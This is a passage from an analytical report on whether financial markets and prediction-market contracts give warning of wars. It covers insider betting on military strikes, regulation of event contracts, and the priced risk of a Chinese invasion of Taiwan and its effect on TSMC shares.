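The low figure for mobilisations is surprising, since troop movements look more alarming than speeches, but it fits Fearon's point that governments often mobilise hoping to win concessions without a fight. An analyst who knew only that Russia was massing troops near Ukraine in late 2021 could reasonably have started with an estimate near 19%. The American intelligence, the evacuation of embassies and the failure of talks were then reasons to raise it.

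Rao criticises academic models that cover every pair of countries, because most pairs have nothing to fight about. Roughly 195 countries make about 19,000 pairs. If two pairs start a war in a typical year, the average chance is about 0.01%, and a warning sign that multiplies the odds by 100 raises it to only 1%. In a crisis that already has a 17% chance of war, the same sign would raise the chance to 95%. But the sign would probably be less informative in a crisis, where threats and mobilisations are common. Forecasters who start from all pairs and treat the signs as independent can therefore produce estimates that are far too low, or far too high if they count the same tension several times.

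ViEWS, an early-warning system developed by researchers in Sweden and Norway, makes monthly forecasts of political violence for countries and smaller areas within them. It serves a different purpose from an event contract, because a government or aid agency may need to know where many people are likely to die in the coming months, whatever the exact trigger. Such forecasts are easiest where there is already fighting. *Whether Is Not When* cites work by Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh, who found that the start of a conflict is hardest to predict in places without recent violence. Wars between states often start in such places, and models have few past cases to learn from.

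*Whether Is Not When* includes a limited test of whether models and market prices work better together. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on price patterns from other conflicts and used it to predict events within a week. Its warnings were less reliable than a simple calculation from the current prices. This suggests that past price patterns add little, but the model did not use data on troops, deaths or political conditions, so the test doesn't show whether financial prices would improve a system such as ViEWS.

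Contracts are probably the best of these sources for questions such as whether one named country will strike another by June, provided that enough people trade them. But they exist only for crises that already interest bettors. For 76 of the 208 events on Polymarket, the main contract opened less than a week before the event, so it could not have given a week's warning. Base rates and models are available years earlier, and for countries that no bettor is watching.

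### Shares before secret coups

Prices can also move because someone knows a secret. The clearest historical evidence concerns coups that the US Central Intelligence Agency supported during the Cold War. *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information* (Dube, Kaplan and Naidu, 2011) studied companies that had lost property to the governments of countries such as Iran, Guatemala and Chile and could expect to recover it after a coup. It compared their share prices with the then-secret dates on which American officials authorised the operations.

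When a government had taken all of a company's property, the company's shares rose about 9% more than expected in the four days after a coup was secretly authorised, and more than 13% over 16 days. More of the total gain came after the secret authorisations than after the coups. The economists found no such effect for Cuba, where the plans were widely known and the operation went badly.

Outsiders could hardly have used these gains as a warning. A 9% rise in the shares of a fruit or copper company has many possible causes, and only someone who already suspected a coup would have linked the rise to one. The researchers could interpret the gains because the government declassified the dates decades later.

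### The dispute over 7 October 2023

The same difficulty affects claims that someone profited from Hamas's attack on Israel. In *Trading on Terror?*, Jackson and Mitts (2023) reported that short selling of the main US-listed fund of Israeli shares rose sharply a few days before the attack. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back at a lower price. They also found unusual short selling of Israeli companies in Tel Aviv, and calculated that short selling 4.43 million Bank Leumi shares had earned 3.2 billion shekels.

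The Tel Aviv Stock Exchange replied that they had confused the currency units. It quotes prices in agorot, or hundredths of a shekel, so the profit was about 32 million shekels (roughly $8 million). The original figure should have looked suspicious because it implied a profit of over 700 shekels per share, many times the share price.

The correction reduces the profit but does not explain the trades. Investors sell short when they expect a price to fall or want protection in case it does. In the autumn of 2023 they had reasons other than advance knowledge of the attack to short Israeli shares, including a bitter conflict over the powers of the courts and a worldwide rise in interest rates. Jackson and Mitts did not know who placed the trades, so they could not establish that the sellers knew about the attack.

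### Bets on military operations

Such trading is easier to spot in event contracts because a bet on a specific event has fewer innocent explanations. Mitts and Ofir report in *From Iran to Taylor Swift* that in the hours before the attack on Iran on 28 February 2026, six new Polymarket accounts bet on a strike by that date and made about $1.2 million. One account made its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance of a strike. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that eight accounts had made $1.8 million from similar bets on the American strikes on Iran in June 2025.

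Prosecutors have charged a US soldier over bets on a different operation, the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. The Justice Department accuses the soldier, Gannon Ken Van Dyke, of using classified information to bet on the raid, which he helped plan and carry out. Axios' *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid* (2026) reports that, according to the indictment, he opened a Polymarket account in December and made more than $400,000. CBS News reports that his bets included one on Maduro losing power by 31 January, and that Polymarket says it reported the suspicious activity to the government.

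Van Dyke pleaded not guilty. His lawyers planned to ask the court to dismiss the indictment, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge sets trial date for soldier accused of profiting $400,000*. Cohen (2026) reports in *US soldier faces trial on charges of gambling on Maduro ouster* that the trial was due to start on 7 December. Israeli prosecutors have charged a civilian and a military reservist with using classified information to profit on Polymarket.

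The Anti-Corruption Data Collective also looked for informed trading across the whole exchange. It examined "longshot" bets, which it defines as purchases of at least $2,500 within an hour at an average price of 35 cents or less. These bets won 52% of the time in markets on military matters, compared with 14% across all markets.

That would be far too high for luck if the bets were independent, but many of them concerned the same few strikes and won together. It also does not mean that cheap military contracts pay off 52% of the time, because large bets can cluster on the winning contracts. Suppose ten contracts cost 20 cents each and two of them pay, as the price implies. If each winner attracts five large bets and each loser attracts one, 10 of the 18 bets win, or 56%. The result suggests that some large bettors knew more than the public, not that the public misjudged the odds given the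 information it had.

Mitts and Ofir screened more than 93,000 markets from February 2024 to February 2026. They looked for unusually large, profitable and well-timed bets on one side of a question, and flagged 210,718 account-market pairs. The flagged traders won 69.9% of the time and made an estimated $143 million more than expected. The high win rate is partly a result of the selection method, since profitability was one of the criteria for flagging a trader. Mitts and Ofir acknowledge that some of these trades may be coincidences or parts of a larger strategy.

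### Does inside trading give useful warning?

Insiders seem to trade too late, and in amounts too small, to give the public much notice. In *Whether Is Not When*, the share of conflict events priced at 50 cents or more rose from 56% a day ahead to 64% six hours ahead and 78% a minute ahead. Part of the late rise may come from early news reports that the researchers missed. In the same paper, recent purchases by new accounts, large accounts or accounts with a record of good timing did not improve on the current price in predicting an event within one or three days.

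Even a few hours' warning could matter to an air-defence crew. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* identifies 152 accounts that specialise in one or two types of market, including military ones, and win at least three-quarters of their longshot bets. Together they have won over $8 million. More than half of these accounts made their first such bet within two days of joining. Before the strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026, large traders and automated accounts copied their positions, which made the signal more visible. The group argues that foreign intelligence agencies can watch these trades too.

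But the group chose these accounts after seeing which bets had won. An intelligence officer watching live would also see new accounts that make large bets on a strike and lose. Even on 28 February, when informed traders were apparently already buying, the price an hour before the news implied that an attack that day was unlikely. A country already on alert might have acted on the bets, but one that reacted to every burst of betting would face many false alarms.

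### What regulators have done

*The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026) reports that in 2024 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates event contracts in the US, proposed an outright ban on contracts about war, then withdrew the proposal in February 2026. On 4 December it approved reviewing contracts individually instead. EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) reports that the CFTC expects to reject the overwhelming majority of contracts that settle directly on war. If it issues no order within 90 days, a contract can stay on the market.

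The rule applies when a contract's outcome depends on an act of war itself. It may not cover a contract on whether a president will leave office by a given date, because a resignation would also settle the bet. Van Dyke is accused of trading a contract of this kind.

The CFTC will also require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities, under a reporting system that starts on 29 January 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). This may deter insiders on regulated exchanges such as Kalshi. Customers can use Polymarket's global site without identifying themselves, and Mitts and Ofir note that most of the suspicious trades they know of took place on Polymarket.

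American insider trading law also fits these bets poorly. The main rules cover securities such as shares, and most contracts on military events are probably not securities. A wire fraud charge may require the stolen information to have had commercial value to its owner, which is hard to show for a battle plan. Mitts and Ofir want the CFTC to make clear that a soldier who bets on classified plans breaches a duty to the government. Stricter enforcement would probably make prices less informative in the last hours before an attack, but that would benefit the soldiers taking part.

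### Prices that governments can fake

A government planning a surprise attack might want the odds to look low. Suppose other traders think an attack has a 30% chance, and the government wants the price to stay at 10 cents. It has to sell Yes shares at 10 cents to everyone who wants them. If they buy a million shares, the government collects $100,000 and pays out $1 million when it attacks. It loses $900,000, which is less than the cost of a single cruise missile of many types. A government that wants to look threatening can instead buy a million shares at 60 cents, losing $600,000 if it does not attack.

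Other traders limit such manipulation because they can profit from it. If they bought 50 million shares at 10 cents, keeping the odds low would cost the attacker $45 million. But they would have to be fairly confident, since a suspiciously low price might also mean that someone knows the attack is off. Automated traders that copy other accounts' bets make deception easier, because a government could open a few new accounts, bet on an attack it does not intend to launch, and let these traders spread the false alarm. Odds on a small market are therefore weaker evidence of a government's intentions than an embassy evacuation, which is harder to fake.

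Bets can also give officials a reason to change what happens. Holman, in *Public Citizen Comment to CFTC on Regulating Prediction Markets*, warns that people may manipulate events such as wars to enrich themselves. A head of government is unlikely to start a war for the sums available on Polymarket, but an officer with some control over the timing of a raid could determine which contract pays by scheduling it before or after midnight.

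A forecast from an event contract can also be self-defeating, as Chadefaux suggested of war forecasts in general. If a leak raises the price of a contract on a strike, the attacker may postpone, and traders who were right about the plan will look wrong. The contract for a strike on Iran by the end of January 2026 reached 78 cents six weeks before the strikes came. Traders may have misjudged American intentions, or the United States may have postponed a planned attack.

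## How much risk of a war over Taiwan is in prices, and would prices warn of one?

Traders on Polymarket put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by the end of 2027 at 13% in late July 2026. Share prices can't be used to check that figure, because hopes for AI have lifted shares in the same companies that a war would ruin. Prices would probably give some warning of an invasion that took weeks to prepare. But every past alarm over Taiwan has been false, and an invasion would remain unlikely even after a new alarm.

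Taiwan has governed itself since 1949, when the losing side in China's civil war retreated there. China claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force. The Straits Times reported in *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026) that US officials believe President Xi Jinping told his armed forces to be ready to take Taiwan by 2027, though China has never confirmed this.

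### What a war would do to the supply of AI chips

Taiwan has roughly 92% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced chips, according to Invezz's *A $10-trillion reckoning* (2026). That figure was already circulating before the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began production in Arizona, so the current share is probably somewhat lower. TSMC owns nearly all of this capacity and makes chips that other companies design, including the Nvidia processors that train and run many of the largest AI models. *Taiwan* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy Continuum Economics, cites US government data showing that American technology companies get 45% of their advanced chips directly from Taiwan. Counting indirect supplies could raise that share.

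TSMC's Arizona plants would help less than their output suggests, because the company sends the chips made there back to Taiwan for finishing. Continuum expects American production to become self-sustaining only between 2028 and 2030, and thinks the United States will still need imports after that. A war in 2027 would therefore interrupt the supply from Arizona too.

Bloomberg estimates that an invasion of Taiwan could cost the world up to $10 trillion in the first year, or roughly 10% of global output, far more than the 2008 financial crisis or the pandemic did. It estimates that a blockade could cost about half as much. These estimates are rough because the world has never lost its main source of advanced chips.

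### How a small yearly risk lowers a share price

The two-state formula suits a crisis that will end in war or peace within months. The danger to Taiwan may last for decades, and a shareholder in TSMC bears a little of it every year. Suppose that a share will pay a dividend of D next year, that the dividend grows at a rate g, and that investors want a return of r. In a safe world the share is worth D/(r − g). If there is also a chance h each year of a war that destroys a fraction L of the share's value, investors lose an average of h · L a year and need that much more in return:

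P = D / (r − g + h · L)

If r − g is 4%, the price without war risk is 25 times the dividend. A 1% yearly chance of total loss lowers it to 20 times the dividend, a discount of 20%. A 2% yearly chance of losing half the value gives the same price.

| Average yearly loss from war (h · L) | Price as a multiple of the dividend | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | – |
| 0.5% | 22.2 | 11% |
| 1% | 20 | 20% |
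| 2% | 16.7 | 33% |
| 5% | 11.1 | 56% |

The discount is large because the formula assumes the danger never ends. If the danger lasted only for the next year, a 5% chance of total loss would lower the price by about 5% instead of 56%. Investors' views about the 2030s and 2040s therefore matter more to TSMC's share price than their views about 2027.

Correcting for risk aversion lowers the chance of war that prices imply. If a war would cut investors' consumption by 10%, then using Margalef's figure for risk aversion, a price that implies a 1% yearly chance of war means investors believe the chance is about 0.7%.

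### AI hopes and war fears in the same shares

To calculate the war discount, an analyst has to estimate what TSMC would be worth if nobody feared a war, which depends on how much AI companies will spend on chips. If a 1% yearly chance that war makes the shares worthless lowers the price from 25 times the dividend to 20, the price returns to 25 once investors expect dividends to grow one percentage point faster. The price alone therefore doesn't show whether investors see no risk of war or see a risk that faster growth offsets.

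Taiwan's main share index, the Taiex, closed just below 50,000 on 7 October 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiex edges lower ahead of 50,000-point mark* (2026). That was more than double its level of May 2025. Investors may have grown less afraid of war in those months, or they may have grown more afraid but raised their profit forecasts enough to outweigh the fear.

Daily movements are no easier to interpret. On 28 July the index suffered its third-largest fall in points, which dealers blamed on doubts about AI spending, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiex suffers third steepest point drop amid AI spending concerns* (2026). On 15 October it had its sixth-largest. That same day Taiwan's defence ministry said it was watching for large Chinese exercises, as Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan watching for large-scale PLA drills as peak season nears* (2026) reports. Technology shares led the October fall,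 but they would lead a fall caused by fear of war as well. (Records in points also sound worse than they are. At 50,000, a fall of 3% is 1,500 points.)

Comparing TSMC's price with those of other chip companies removes some of the effect of AI, because good news about AI raises them all. But many of these companies depend on TSMC. Suppose each year has a 1% chance of a war that would destroy TSMC and halve the value of Nvidia, and that the two companies are otherwise identical. TSMC would trade at 20 times its dividend and Nvidia at 22.2. The gap is 10%, half of the true 20% discount on TSMC. A comparison with Intel could instead overstate the discount, since Intel has its own plants in the United States and might gain customers in a war.

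Past volatility is also a poor guide to the potential loss. *Portfolio Optimization under Heavy Tails and Asymmetric Volatility* (2026) studies 30 investment funds linked to Taiwan or to related markets and industries, and argues that ordinary measures of variance describe rare but severe disruptions badly. It uses more refined measures of extreme losses, but its data run from February 2015 to February 2025, a decade without a war over Taiwan.

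### Currency options, default insurance and ships

The prices of currency options have less to do with AI. A war would weaken the Taiwan dollar, so one possible measure of the fear of war is the price of options that pay if the currency falls, compared with options that pay if it rises by the same amount. American interest rates and tariffs also affect these prices, as do Taiwan's life insurers, which trade heavily to protect their large US dollar investments, and the central bank, which steadies the exchange rate.

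A more basic difficulty is that investors could not settle their trades in an invasion, according to Mukesh Dave, a fund manager in Singapore. He told Reuters that "the currency might disappear altogether" (*No place to hide from any China-Taiwan conflict, investors say*, 2025). Local fund managers said that they could insure against a market fall caused by fear of war, but not against war itself. The prices of options on Taiwanese shares and on the Taiwan dollar therefore mostly reflect how likely investors think a war scare is.

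Credit default swaps on China are also a poor guide to the risk of war. The Chinese government owes little in foreign currency and has over $3 trillion of reserves, so it could afford to pay its debts even during an expensive war. It might stop paying because of sanctions, as Russia did in 2022, so the premium on the swaps depends on what Western governments would do as well as on the chance of war. The premium also rises and falls with worries about China's economy and property market.

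The price of insuring ships in the Taiwan Strait against war damage is probably the clearest signal of a blockade. Insurers can change it within days, and it doesn't depend on Nvidia's profits. But standard policies end automatically if war breaks out between any two of China, the United States, Britain, France and Russia. The premium therefore doesn't reflect the risk of such a war, which would do the most damage.

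Investors who can't buy reliable protection against a war must either stay in the market or leave. Foreigners withdrew nearly $11 billion from Taiwanese shares in the first months of 2025, though Reuters attributes much of this to tariffs and the economy. Li Fang-kuo, who chairs a Taiwanese investment advisory firm, thought foreigners were misreading the risk of war. If the most worried investors leave, prices will reflect the beliefs of calmer ones such as Li. Similarly, investors in Norwegian bonds in 1940 were less alarmed in Oslo than in Stockholm.

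Losses in Russia made some foreign investors more careful about Taiwan. An analyst at an American fund company told the Taipei Times (2023) that some European investors could not afford another such loss. The analyst's company was watching the risk but did not yet see a need to reduce its holdings.

### What event contracts imply

Unlike share prices, the prices of event contracts don't depend on AI profits. Reuters reported in May 2025 that the odds of an invasion on Polymarket had risen to 12% from almost nothing earlier that year. On 29 July 2026, the odds of an invasion by the end of 2027 were 13%, according to Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?*, a page that tracks Polymarket prices. Trading over the previous day came to only $16,400.

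If bettors give up 4% a year in interest, a price of 13 cents is consistent with a true chance of about 8% to 14%. Bettors tend to overpay for unlikely events, so the lower end is more plausible. Continuum made a similar estimate in January 2026, putting the chance of an invasion or full blockade in 2027 at 10%. It gave a further 10–20% chance to a temporary quarantine, in which China's coast guard would stop and inspect some ships sailing to and from Taiwan.

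A chance of 8–14% over the 17 months to the deadline is roughly 6–10% a year. If TSMC's shareholders expected that yearly chance of total loss to last forever, the shares would trade 60–71% below what they would be worth if peace were certain, but only 8–14% below it if they expected the danger to end in 2027. To check the contract against the share price, an analyst therefore needs to know how long investors think the danger will last, which can't be inferred from any contract that ends in 2027.

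### Thirty years of false alarms

China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan in 1995 and again in March 1996, before the island's first direct presidential election, but did not invade. Frightened savers started a bank run. Taiwanese moved $5 billion abroad in the first two weeks of March, according to a newspaper report cited in The Christian Science Monitor's *Taiwan Moves To Restore Shaken Investor Confidence*. Investors also cancelled or postponed two-thirds of the 24 projects in mainland China that Taiwan's government had approved in January and February.

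*Hurting without Hitting* (He, Nielsson and Wang, 2015) studies six such moments between the 1995–96 crisis and early 2006. Most began with a statement, such as a Taiwanese president's description of relations with China as "state-to-state". It compares share returns on the day of the news and the next trading day with returns in the 20 trading days on either side.

| | Change over two days |
|---|---|
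| Average Taiwanese company | −4.1% |
| Taiex | −3.3% |
| Chinese shares | −1.4% to −2.4% |
| Extra fall for Chinese companies on the coast nearest Taiwan | −0.5% |
| Extra fall for Taiwanese companies with ties to the pro-independence side, compared with companies tied to its opponents | −0.4% |

The extra fall for companies on the Chinese coast is the best evidence that investors feared a war, because Taiwanese missiles could reach those provinces. It remained after He and colleagues accounted for trade with Taiwan, and companies in neighbouring provinces had no extra fall. The extra fall for politically connected companies was concentrated in industries that export to the mainland, which suggests a different fear, that China would punish its opponents economically.

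If fear of war caused the whole 4.1% fall, and investors expected a war to make their shares worthless, they raised their estimate of the chance of war by about four percentage points. If each of six crises had a 4% chance of leading to war, there would be a 78% chance that all six ended peacefully. So the six false alarms don't show that investors overreacted.

He and colleagues found that, on average across six events, Taiwanese shares had lost 10.9% after 20 trading days and were still down after about 50. If investors had mainly feared an attack, shares should have recovered when none came. He and colleagues conclude that the tension did real economic damage. However, much of the longer-term loss came from a further drop between the 15th and 20th days, and with only six events in the average, unrelated news after one or two of them could have caused that drop.

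Fear was also too common to work as a warning. From June 2006 to September 2011, a research centre asked 1,000 Taiwanese each month whether they expected relations with China to get better or worse. The public expected more tension in 30 of the 63 months, and daily share returns were about 0.27 percentage points lower in those months.

In July 1999, rumours of an imminent Chinese attack were enough to push down Taiwanese share prices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of Attack by China Jolts Taiwan Stocks*. Taiwan's finance minister denied the rumours and spoke of a $31 billion fund to support the market. Such a fund can calm a panic, but it also makes prices less informative, as government support for London's markets did in 1914.

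### Have investors stopped listening?

Markets did not react severely to much larger Chinese manoeuvres in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Goldman Sachs' Cross-Strait Risk Index, which counts news articles about tension, did reach a record that month. *Scared Strait*, a report by the think tank CSIS on crisis exercises it held with investors and companies, attributes the lack of a severe reaction mostly to the manoeuvres going as investors had predicted.

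The two-day exercise of April 2025 is harder to judge because it ended on the day President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. Reuters reports that the exercise added to investors' worries. A US official told Reuters that China's exercises in 2025 were smaller and less threatening than those of recent years, and that they grew somewhat again in 2026.

In April 2026 the Chinese aircraft carrier Liaoning sailed through the Taiwan Strait, and the odds of an invasion by the end of June fell from 3% to 2.2% in one small market, according to Miller (2026), in *Current Market Outlook on Chinese Military Movements and Potential Invasion of Taiwan*. Miller attributes the fall to traders seeing the voyage as routine posturing, but a change of less than a cent in a contract priced at about three cents is weak evidence.

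Investors may be calm because they have grown used to the exercises or because, as in the long peace before 1914, they have learned sensibly from experience. If one large exercise in 50 were cover for an invasion that destroyed TSMC, the company's shares should fall by at most 2% when an exercise begins, and by less if investors had expected the exercise. The share price on the day before an invasion would therefore be almost the same whether investors had judged the risk correctly or underestimated it.

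Habituation is still dangerous because, if China wanted its attack to be a surprise, it would start from the kind of military exercise that investors have learned to ignore.

### What investors said they would do

Before Taiwan's 2024 elections, CSIS held closed-door exercises with participants including hedge funds, pension funds, investment banks and multinational companies. It asked how they would respond to scenarios ranging from an accidental collision to a full-scale invasion. The exercises filled a gap, because government war games often leave out disruption to the world economy.

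Participants said they would react more to unexpected events than to large ones. A big military exercise that looked temporary would cause little selling. But if a Chinese and a Taiwanese fighter jet collided, prices would fall almost immediately, even if experts expected diplomats to resolve the matter, as diplomats did when a Chinese jet hit an American surveillance plane in 2001. Hedge funds would be among the first to sell, possibly within hours, and would dump shares in Chinese companies listed in New York in case sanctions followed.

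Investors fear being unable to sell if the market closes. A fund manager who thinks a collision has a 95% chance of ending peacefully may still sell, because buying back later costs little compared with being trapped. If many managers do this, prices fall by more than their beliefs about war would justify. Prices could therefore overstate the risk of war after a collision, yet give no warning during a familiar exercise.

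Uncertainty about the American response and a credible threat of united sanctions would both make the selling worse. CSIS expects a war, or one that seemed imminent, to do far more financial damage than the sanctions, at least at first. Damage to trade and production would take longer to appear, unless China imposed a blockade or fighting began. A company that buys AI chips might therefore see share prices collapse before its deliveries stopped.

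People in an exercise risk no money and know the organisers are interested in crises, so they may exaggerate how fast they would sell. The reaction they described to expected military drills fits the calm in markets in August 2022, but the reaction they described to a collision over the strait has not yet been tested.

### Is the present price too high or too low?

Michael DeSombre, the senior US diplomat for East Asia, said in October 2026 that investors were "overpricing the risk" of something happening across the strait, according to Taipei Times' *Strait war risk exaggerated* (2026). He argued that military and diplomatic deterrence was working, that Xi was a rational actor, and that investors had made too much of the 2027 date. In the quoted remarks, he doesn't give a probability or name the assets he considers mispriced. Because of his job, he also has a reason to sound confident, as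 Zelensky did before Russia's invasion.

A week earlier, other US officials had told Reuters that they considered an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely, partly because an anti-corruption campaign had disrupted China's armed forces. Investigations and expulsions had left a seven-member military commission with only two active members, one of them Xi. China also wanted to see the result of Taiwan's 2028 election, which might bring in a friendlier government. One official suggested that the risk would rise in 2028 if the ruling party won again.

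This assessment matters a great deal for a contract that expires at the end of 2027, but very little for TSMC's shares. If investors come to expect a 5% chance of total loss in 2028 instead of 2027, shareholders gain a 5% chance of one more year of dividends. In the valuation example, a year's dividend is 4% of the peaceful price, so the shares should rise by only 0.2%. To show that shareholders overprice the risk, DeSombre would need to argue that the danger is low for decades, not only until 2028.

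Liu (2026), in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, offers evidence about the longer term from Fujian, the Chinese province opposite Taiwan. When he was growing up there, people expected a war. The province is now building railways and industrial parks, and expanding an airport three kilometres from Kinmen, an island that Taiwan controls. Liu thinks a government planning an imminent war would not invest this way. Spending is better evidence of intentions than speeches, but it is not conclusive. Russia finished Nord Stream 2, an $11 billion gas pipeline to Germany, less than six months before it invaded Ukraine.

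Investors may be neglecting the risk of a war over Taiwan, given how much they could lose, but high share prices don't prove it. Invezz argues that the AI-led rally in American shares would probably collapse if Taiwan's chip plants stopped working. Investors also find the risk hard to insure against, and many have responded by ignoring it or staying away. If there were a 10% chance of a war that halved the value of American technology companies, their shares should be about 5% cheaper than in a safe world. During an AI boom, nobody could tell whether prices included that discount.

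Public estimates of the risk differ less than the rhetoric suggests. An event with an 8–14% chance is unlikely, as the US officials say, but serious enough to justify the worry. Market prices are consistent with a fair estimate of the risk, but also with one that is too high or too low by a factor of two or more.

### What would an alarm be worth?

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that the chance of an invasion starting in any given fortnight is 0.1%, or about 2.6% a year. An analyst picks a rule for what counts as an alarm in prices, and the rule gives an alarm before 60% of invasions and in 5% of quiet fortnights. Then

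chance of invasion after an alarm = (0.001 × 0.60) / (0.001 × 0.60 + 0.999 × 0.05) = 1.2%

chance of invasion after calm = (0.001 × 0.40) / (0.001 × 0.40 + 0.999 × 0.95) = 0.04%

In 10,000 fortnights, there would be ten invasions, six of them after an alarm, and about 500 false alarms. An alarm would therefore multiply the chance of an invasion by 12, but only to 1.2%. That would justify any precaution that costs less than 1.2% of the loss it would prevent, such as bringing forward a delivery of chips, but not closing a factory.

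The analyst can set the 5% by choosing a stricter or looser rule, but the 60% is a guess. If alarms preceded only 20% of invasions, the chance of an invasion after an alarm would be 0.4%.

The rule would also work differently in a crisis. Suppose the chance of invasion has already risen to 5% a fortnight. If only 5% of peaceful fortnights still produced a false alarm, an alarm would raise the chance to 39%. But rumours move prices more in a crisis, so false alarms would be more common. If 30% of peaceful fortnights produced one, the chance of invasion after an alarm would be only about 10%.

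An analyst can also easily count the same evidence twice. If satellite pictures show landing ships gathering, and TSMC's shares fall because investors have seen the pictures, an analyst who has already seen them learns nothing new from the fall. Prices add information only if some investors know more than the analyst or have judged the same news better.

### Blockade, islet or sudden strike

A full-scale invasion would probably give the longest warning. China would have to gather ships, troops and supplies on its coast for what one US official called the most difficult military operation since the Allied landings in Normandy. Investors had almost four months to watch Russia's similar build-up on land before it invaded Ukraine. However, Taiwanese officials say that constant Chinese air and naval operations would leave their forces less time to respond (Chung 2026, *Amid PLA pressure, Taiwan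 starts drill to simulate rapid deployment*). These operations also make it harder for investors to tell preparations from routine activity. US officials also think China has learned from Ukraine and Iran to move fast once an invasion begins, which would leave less time to react after the first shot but would not necessarily shorten the preparations.

A blockade might have no clear first day. It could begin as a quarantine, which Continuum thinks China might use to put pressure on Taiwan before the elections of January 2028. In August 2026 a Chinese coast guard cutter, a research ship and a militia fishing boat sailed together more than 30 nautical miles off Taiwan's east coast. Taiwan's defence ministry said that China was using law enforcement and research as pretexts to expand its activities without triggering a conflict. If a quarantine's inspections slowly became a blockade, prices would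 fall in steps as it tightened. Most chips leave Taiwan by air, but a blockade could still stop production because the plants depend on fuel that arrives by sea. Investors might have months of warning before that happened, even if they had none before the first inspection.

China could seize an islet such as Kinmen with forces already stationed nearby, so prices might give only a few days' warning or none, as in Crimea. Losing the islet would have little effect on TSMC's profits, but the company's shares would fall because investors would think a larger war more likely. If the seizure raised the chance of a war that destroyed TSMC from 2% to 15%, the shares should lose about 13%. That fall would be a warning of an attack on the main island, though it could be a false alarm, like the panic in Moscow in March 2014.

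A sudden missile strike would need the least visible preparation. Oil rose two days before Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, but only because the United States was withdrawing embassy staff. Without a similar clue, prices before a strike on Taiwan would probably look normal. Prices might react first in New York, since a strike at 3 a.m. in Taipei would come during the afternoon there, while TSMC's American shares were still trading.
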